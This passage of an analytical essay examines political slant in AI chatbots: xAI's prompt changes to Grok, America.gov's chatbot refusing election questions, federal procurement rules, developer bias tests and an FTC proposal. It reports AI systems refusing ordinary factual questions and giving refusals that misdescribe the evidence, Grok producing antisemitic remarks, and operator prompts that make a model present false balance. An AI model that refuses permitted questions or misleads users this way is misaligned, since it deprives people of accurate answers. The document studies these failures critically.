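| 16 May | Version tested by the *Times* | Would not say whether left or right had been more violent since 2016 "without neutral statistics" |
| 6 July | xAI told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers | Associated the left with more violent incidents |
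| Soon afterwards | xAI temporarily withdrew that instruction | Had praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks |
| 11 July | xAI told Grok not to "blindly trust" secondary sources such as the mainstream media | Had moved right on more than half of the 41 questions |
| 15 July | xAI restored an earlier prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers | – |

An auditor would want this design. A version of Grok sold to businesses without these prompts gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. Together these results are good evidence that xAI's instructions changed what Grok said about politics.

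The number of answers that moved left also matters, though, and "more than half" leaves it out. If 21 answers moved right and 5 moved left, a split that uneven would occur by chance only about once in 400 tries. With 21 and 15, it would occur about 40% of the time. The neutral answers from the version without prompts make chance an unlikely explanation, but the count alone cannot rule it out. The prompts may also have worked differently on X than in the developer interface, since Wang and colleagues found that adding circulated prompts to other companies' models did not reproduce those companies' chat products.

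Neither of the July instructions mentions a party or a policy. Grok's answers on government and the economy moved most. It still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, although someone who read "politically incorrect" in the published prompt might have expected blunter answers on those subjects. Kröger and Barkett tried their permutation test on an edited Grok 4 prompt. The test could detect that such a change had occurred, but not its political direction.

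### Correcting a slant

The *Times* measured political slant, not how well the answers fit the evidence. Musk defended the changes by saying the original answers were slanted. In June 2025 Grok had told a user that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly", and Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix.

This complaint has a reasonable argument behind it. Every commercial assistant's fine-tuning reflects its developer's choices, and some groups wrote far more of its training text than others. Its answers without the operator's instruction are therefore not necessarily neutral, even if they agree with those of ChatGPT and Gemini, since all three could lean the same way. If a model is overconfident on an open question because its sources mostly took one side, an instruction to distrust those sources could improve its answers.

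But the argument only works where the new answers are closer to the evidence than the old ones, and on the violence question they probably were not. Multiple studies supported the June answer, which was about deaths. The July answer was about the number of incidents, so the two do not strictly contradict each other. A good reply would have given both measures and explained how researchers decide which attacks count as political. The instruction instead replaced one partial answer with another, without evident support from better data.

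Most questions about what government should do can't be checked this way. An operator and a critic can disagree about whether the operator's prompt made the answers fairer, but neither can use the 41 questions to show that the assistant became more or less accurate.

### America.gov's first two days

President Trump launched America.gov on 29 September 2026 as a single entrance to federal services. The White House's National Design Studio built it, and the General Services Administration (GSA), a federal agency, runs it. Stan (2026), in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*, reports that the site uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok and answers from about 29,000 government websites. The government is therefore the operator, and Google and xAI supply the models.

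On its first day, the America.gov chatbot contradicted several of the president's claims in answers to the Associated Press (Weissert, 2026, *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*). It said that federal sources do not show fraud that changed the 2020 election. Citing federal climate pages, it attributed recent warming largely to human emissions and added that the climate has also changed for natural reasons "over long periods". That addition isn't false balance, because it is true and concerns a different timescale, and the chatbot had already identified human emissions as the main cause of recent warming.

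Then some of the answers changed. Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, tested the site three times on launch day. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, compared results from colleagues around the country. The news agency AFP, in *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026), asked the same question on both days.

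| When | Reported by | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September, morning | Legum | Have grocery prices fallen since Biden left office? | Official prices have not fallen sharply |
| During Trump's launch event | Weissert | 2020 election, Trump's impeachments and felony convictions | Refused as "political questions" |
| Afternoon | Legum | Grocery prices again | Refused |
| Evening | Legum | Similar claims by Trump | Answered |
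| 30 September, about 9:15 am | Lotz | 2020 election, the Capitol attack, Obama's birthplace | Refused, though a colleague in Arkansas learned that Biden had won |
| 30 September | The Straits Times | Fraud in the 2020 election | Refused, after an answer the day before |
| 30 September | The Straits Times | Did Biden have the "worst inflation" ever? | No, according to official data |
| By Lotz's publication that afternoon | Lotz | The three morning questions | Answered |

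The refusals began while the president was on stage, so they naturally looked like the result of a White House order. *Fortune* blamed the White House in its headline on Weissert's article, and Legum wrote that the chatbot had been "censored". The evidence supports three increasingly specific claims to very different degrees.

The chatbot almost certainly had some restriction on political subjects. Users in different places received similarly worded refusals, one of which mentioned "political commentary, including election results".

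Somebody probably changed the restriction on launch day, though this is not established. The chatbot answered in the morning and refused within hours, on several subjects at once. David Nesting, a former technology official at the government's personnel office, gave Lotz some harmless explanations. A question may be so close to what the model treats as "too political" that it answers on one attempt and refuses on the next. Gemini and Grok may handle the same question differently. The site may also reuse a stored answer for up to two hours.

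Stored answers are compatible with both explanations. They could turn one random refusal into two hours of refusals to the same question, or delay a real change so that some users kept getting the old answer after others had begun to get the new one. Chance explains the mixed results on the second day better than it explains the first afternoon, when a question about grocery prices also failed. However, a question's wording can also affect the response. A user in Florida got one response when asking who had won the election and another when asking what federal sources say about it, and a question that mentions a president's claim may seem more political than one that mentions only prices.

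The least supported claim is that officials made the chatbot refuse in order to protect the president. They had an obvious interest in doing so. But the chatbot kept correcting the inflation claim, and by the second afternoon it was answering Lotz's questions again. Officials might have reversed themselves after bad publicity, or a technical fault might have cleared. The White House's only comment was that the site "will continue to be updated", and the GSA did not immediately answer questions about its restrictions.

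The GSA could settle most of this with a dated record of the prompt, filters and model used for each question. It could then compare the settings from the morning and afternoon of the launch by running each question a hundred times under both, with stored answers switched off.

### Declining and misdescribing

Whatever caused the refusals, they were not false balance, because the chatbot never told users that historians or election officials were divided over who won in 2020. People who get a refusal know they have no answer and can look elsewhere, whereas the supplement shop's customer who reads "experts disagree" has no reason to keep looking.

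Operators often have good reasons to limit an assistant's subjects. The museum doesn't want to be responsible for medical advice, and a bank has nothing to gain from its assistant's views on abortion. Under *Claude's Constitution*, operators may restrict Claude to certain tasks and have it decline some questions, but they may not use it to deceive users, and Claude should tell users what it can't help with even if it can't explain why. The supplement shop would have served its customer better with "We don't answer questions about vaccines, so please ask a doctor or pharmacist" than with its paragraph on each side.

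An assistant that refuses to answer can still misdescribe the evidence in the reason it gives. The first and third replies in this table follow America.gov's reported answers, and the other two are invented.

| Reply to "Who won the 2020 presidential election?" | Does it answer? | Does it misdescribe the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden won, with 306 electoral votes to 232 | Yes | No |
| This site covers only benefits and documents. The National Archives publishes election results. | No | No |
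| I do not provide political commentary, including election results | No | Partly, because it treats a recorded result as commentary |
| Biden was declared the winner, but Americans disagree about who really won | Yes | Yes, because it presents public disagreement as if it bore on the result |

Grok's answer of 16 May 2025 on political violence had the same flaw as the third reply. It declined for lack of "neutral statistics", which suggested that no good data existed. That was a doubtful claim about the evidence, whereas "I can't discuss this" would have been a plain refusal.

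Refusals can also mislead as a group. If a chatbot answers only the questions whose answers suit the operator, each statement it makes may be accurate while its answers as a whole are slanted. The inflation answer is evidence against a pattern this simple on America.gov, but a handful of questions is too few to rule out a subtler one.

An auditor could test for it with matched questions, such as who won the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections, or whether Clinton and Trump were impeached. Suppose the chatbot refuses the 2020 question in 12 of 20 new conversations and the 2016 question in 1 of 20. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. The auditor would then know that the restriction affects the two elections differently, but not whether an instruction mentions 2020 or the model classifies that election as more political.

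Whether an operator is justified in limiting an assistant's topics also depends on what it offers the public. America.gov promises answers from official government sources, and the result of a presidential election is official information. A service that makes this promise has less justification for withholding awkward answers than a museum has for declining medical questions.

The chatbot's reliance on official sources creates another risk. If an agency rewrote its climate pages to describe the cause of warming as disputed, the chatbot could repeat this without any change to its prompt. An auditor who compared its answers only with federal pages would find nothing wrong, so the benchmark has to come from a source the operator doesn't control.

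### What federal buyers ask for

US federal rules for buying AI models require both candour about uncertainty and neutrality. Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. In December, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to apply the order in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025).

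The order has two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Harper (2026) quotes that phrase in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. OMB's restatement leaves out the DEI example.

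The order also bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgements or they are "readily accessible to the end user". So it permits some slant as long as users can find out about it.

OMB sets two levels of information for agencies to collect from vendors. At the minimum level, agencies must request the acceptable use policy, the developer's summary of the model and its tests, user guides, and a way to report bad answers. At the enhanced level, they may also ask for system prompts, particularly those covering what the model does when information is incomplete, contradictory or "subject to individual interpretation". They may also ask for the results of bias tests and for details of any fine-tuning or filters that a reseller added. OMB suggests that public-facing models may need this extra documentation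 but does not require it.

Someone trying to trace inserted doubt would need the prompts and reseller changes in the optional list. The memorandum also discourages agencies from demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, which rules out most methods that examine a model's internals. Because the documents go from vendor to agency, they won't show what is in the system prompt if the agency writes its own, as an operator normally does.

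The contract language came later and is milder. The GSA had planned to write the "unbiased AI principles" into its standard AI clause, but removed most references to them after two rounds of public comment. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and the model "must acknowledge uncertainty" in the same circumstances as in the order. Contractors must also report, within seven days, any material change that significantly increases bias or makes answers less truthful. The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model at any time. The GSA updated the memo containing the clause the day before it launched America.gov, and the clause took effect on 19 October 2026.

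The Pentagon followed with a memo dated 20 October. Harper reports that the memo calls compliance with the White House's directives mandatory but supplies "adaptable templates" that each part of the department can adjust to the purchase and its risks.

### What would count as compliance

None of these documents sets a pass mark. OMB mentions tests with pairs of political prompts, and the GSA clause lets the government choose the tests. A vendor therefore knows that its model must acknowledge uncertainty, but not how often, on which questions, or who will judge whether it has done so.

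The instruction to acknowledge uncertainty where it exists is sound, but it is better to test assistants on settled claims as well as open ones, because an assistant that hedges about everything would get a perfect score on open claims alone. The score is then the share of open claims the assistant hedges minus the share of settled claims it hedges.

| Assistant | Acknowledges doubt on open claims | Expresses doubt on settled claims | Difference |
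|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges everything | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Never hedges | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Presents both sides of health questions | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| Hedges where the evidence is divided | 90% | 5% | 85 points |

The first two assistants rightly get the same score, because users learn nothing from either one's hedging. To pass an assistant, an agency could require it to hedge on at least 80% of open claims and at most 10% of settled ones, with the rates reported separately for each politically contested subject so that good results on engineering don't obscure bad ones on vaccines. The agency would also have to test the assistant as deployed, with the agency's own prompt in place.

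Someone must still decide which claims are settled. The president's order demands scientific inquiry, but he has called climate change a hoax, so vendors may wonder how a government tester would classify an answer about it. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, raises a similar worry in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026). She supports testing for bias but objects that "ideological content" means different things to different people and could become a reason to reject a vendor. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology considers the final clause much better than the drafts and thinks it leaves less room for political misuse, though still some.

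A neutrality rule could produce false balance even if no official asks for it. A vendor that states a contested fact plainly risks a complaint about ideology and perhaps a suspended contract, but adding "some disagree" probably carries no risk. A cautious vendor might therefore add the phrase, much as reporters once quoted climate sceptics.

Defenders of the order can reasonably reply that its text forbids this. Needless doubt about a settled question is neither accurate nor objective, and the order calls for acknowledging uncertainty only where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. On a fair reading, the supplement shop's answer about vaccines would breach the truth-seeking principle. The danger is that enforcers could look for ideology and ignore unwarranted hedging. Researchers could measure whether federal versions of models hedge more than commercial ones by asking both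 the same settled questions.

### How developers test themselves

AI companies also have their own tests of bias, which run into the same difficulty as rules such as OpenAI's *Model Spec*. In October 2025 OpenAI published a test of political bias with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. The prompts on each topic ranged in wording from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative. A grading model checked the answers for five faults: stating political opinions as the assistant's own, covering only one side where several views are legitimate, amplifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's view, and refusing without good reason.

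The word "legitimate" keeps this test from rewarding false balance, as long as the grader applies it well. For example, an answer should lose no points for leaving out the claim that vaccines cause autism. The fifth fault means that an assistant that refuses everything political, as America.gov briefly seemed to do, can't get a good score.

OpenAI estimated from a sample of real traffic that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the overall rate can be low even if the rate among political answers is much higher. If one answer in a thousand concerned a contested political subject and 5% of those were biased, the overall rate would be 0.005%. As with calibration, bias should therefore be measured on the affected topics.

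Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair differ only in political direction, such as one to argue for a Democratic health policy and one to argue for a Republican alternative. A grading model judged whether the two answers were equally helpful, whether each acknowledged opposing views, and whether the assistant refused. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since replaced, scored 95% and 94% for equal helpfulness, but 46% and 28% for acknowledging opposing views. Two models can therefore be almost equally even-handed while differing greatly in how often they mention the other side.

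Paired requests suit questions of value. If an assistant writes a strong essay for one tax policy and a weak one for its rival, something is wrong, whichever policy is better. When the pair concerns a settled fact, however, good answers should differ. "Explain the evidence that the vaccine causes autism" and "explain the evidence that it doesn't" call for different answers because there is almost no evidence for the first claim and a great deal for the second. A grader that rewarded equal length and enthusiasm here would reward false balance.

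The score for opposing views carries a greater risk of rewarding false balance. Suppose a test has 80 value questions and 20 settled factual ones. One assistant mentions opposing views in 90% of its answers to the value questions and 5% of its answers to the factual ones, so it scores 73%. Another mentions them in 90% of both and scores 90%. The second appears more even-handed by 17 points, but the whole difference comes from the factual questions, where the extra views may have misled users. A developer that trained its models to raise this score would teach them to treat settled facts as disputed.

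Leaving out factual questions would only partly avoid the problem, because many political disputes combine facts and values, so some factual claims would remain. A better approach is to label each claim and score it by its type. For a settled claim, the grader should check how the answer treats the opposing view. "Some parents worry about a link, but large studies have found none" mentions the other side and is better for it. Brüggemann and Engesser found this kind of "dismissive quotation" in newspapers.

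Neither company's test measures how an assistant behaves under an operator's prompt. A supplement shop can use a model with an excellent score and instruct it to "present both sides of any health question" without anyone having tested that combination.

### The FTC's proposal

The US Federal Trade Commission enforces the federal law against "unfair or deceptive" business conduct. On 1 July 2026 it asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI companies that distort their systems' answers. The theory is that people expect a chatbot to aim at the truth, so a company that secretly steers it towards something else deceives them.

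The FTC's proposal is about steering AI toward "undisclosed ideological objectives", as quoted in PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026). One example is a company that trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what the company sees as "historical injustices". The FTC also names Colorado's AI law, which it thinks could push companies to alter truthful output to avoid discriminatory results. Under the proposal, complying with such a law would not be a defence.

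Applied evenly, the theory would cover much of the false balance that operators insert. The supplement shop's customer expects an accurate answer about vaccines and doesn't get one, because of an instruction the shop never mentioned. The shop's motive was to avoid complaints, but the law's ban on deception doesn't require an ideological motive. The theory would not help with America.gov, because the law applies to businesses and its operator is a government agency.

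Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that "the government may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". This objection is stronger against a general power over chatbots' answers than against action over a particular false statement. To show that a company had steered its model away from the truth, the FTC would need to establish both what the evidence supports and what the model would have answered otherwise. It could easily establish what the evidence supports about vaccines, but its finding on a contested economic question might depend on which experts the commissioners chose.

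The comment period ended on 31 July. The FTC had not said whether or when it would adopt the statement, and it seems not to have issued a final version by early December 2026.

### What disclosure can and cannot do

The executive order and the FTC's proposal both address disclosure, but the FTC would ask for more. The order makes an exception for judgements "readily accessible to the end user", which might or might not cover a prompt on a website for programmers. Under the FTC's proposal, according to the law firm Reed Smith's summary, *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, a company could avoid deception by telling users repeatedly, clearly and conspicuously that its system puts certain objectives ahead of what they would otherwise expect.

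A notice may do little for the supplement shop's customer. Someone who reads "This assistant presents both sides of health questions" may see that as a virtue and trust the answer about vaccines more. To be honest, the shop would have to add that the assistant does this even when nearly all the evidence is on one side, and few shops would want to disclose that. Even then, the customer would not know which answers the instruction had affected. In Koehler's experiments, exact percentages did not fully offset opposing comments, so a general warning seems unlikely to work better.

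Published prompts are more useful to auditors and journalists. The *Times* could run its test because dated copies of xAI's old prompts were available. A similar archive for America.gov would let outsiders check whether any line changed on the afternoon of 29 September, but the chatbot told Lotz that it could not "share or reconstruct internal instructions".

Operators have some legitimate reasons to keep their prompts secret. Prompts can contain commercial information, and knowing the exact wording of a safeguard makes it easier to get around. But an operator could publish only the instructions about subjects to avoid and how to treat disagreement, and let an independent auditor confirm that nothing relevant is missing. Each published version would need a date and the exact name of the model, because the same instruction can affect two models differently.

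A shop that trained its doubt about vaccines into the model could still publish a harmless prompt, so the record also has to cover any further training, including what the model was trained to say about disputed subjects. OMB's optional list already covers this kind of information from resellers, but only for the agency that buys the model.
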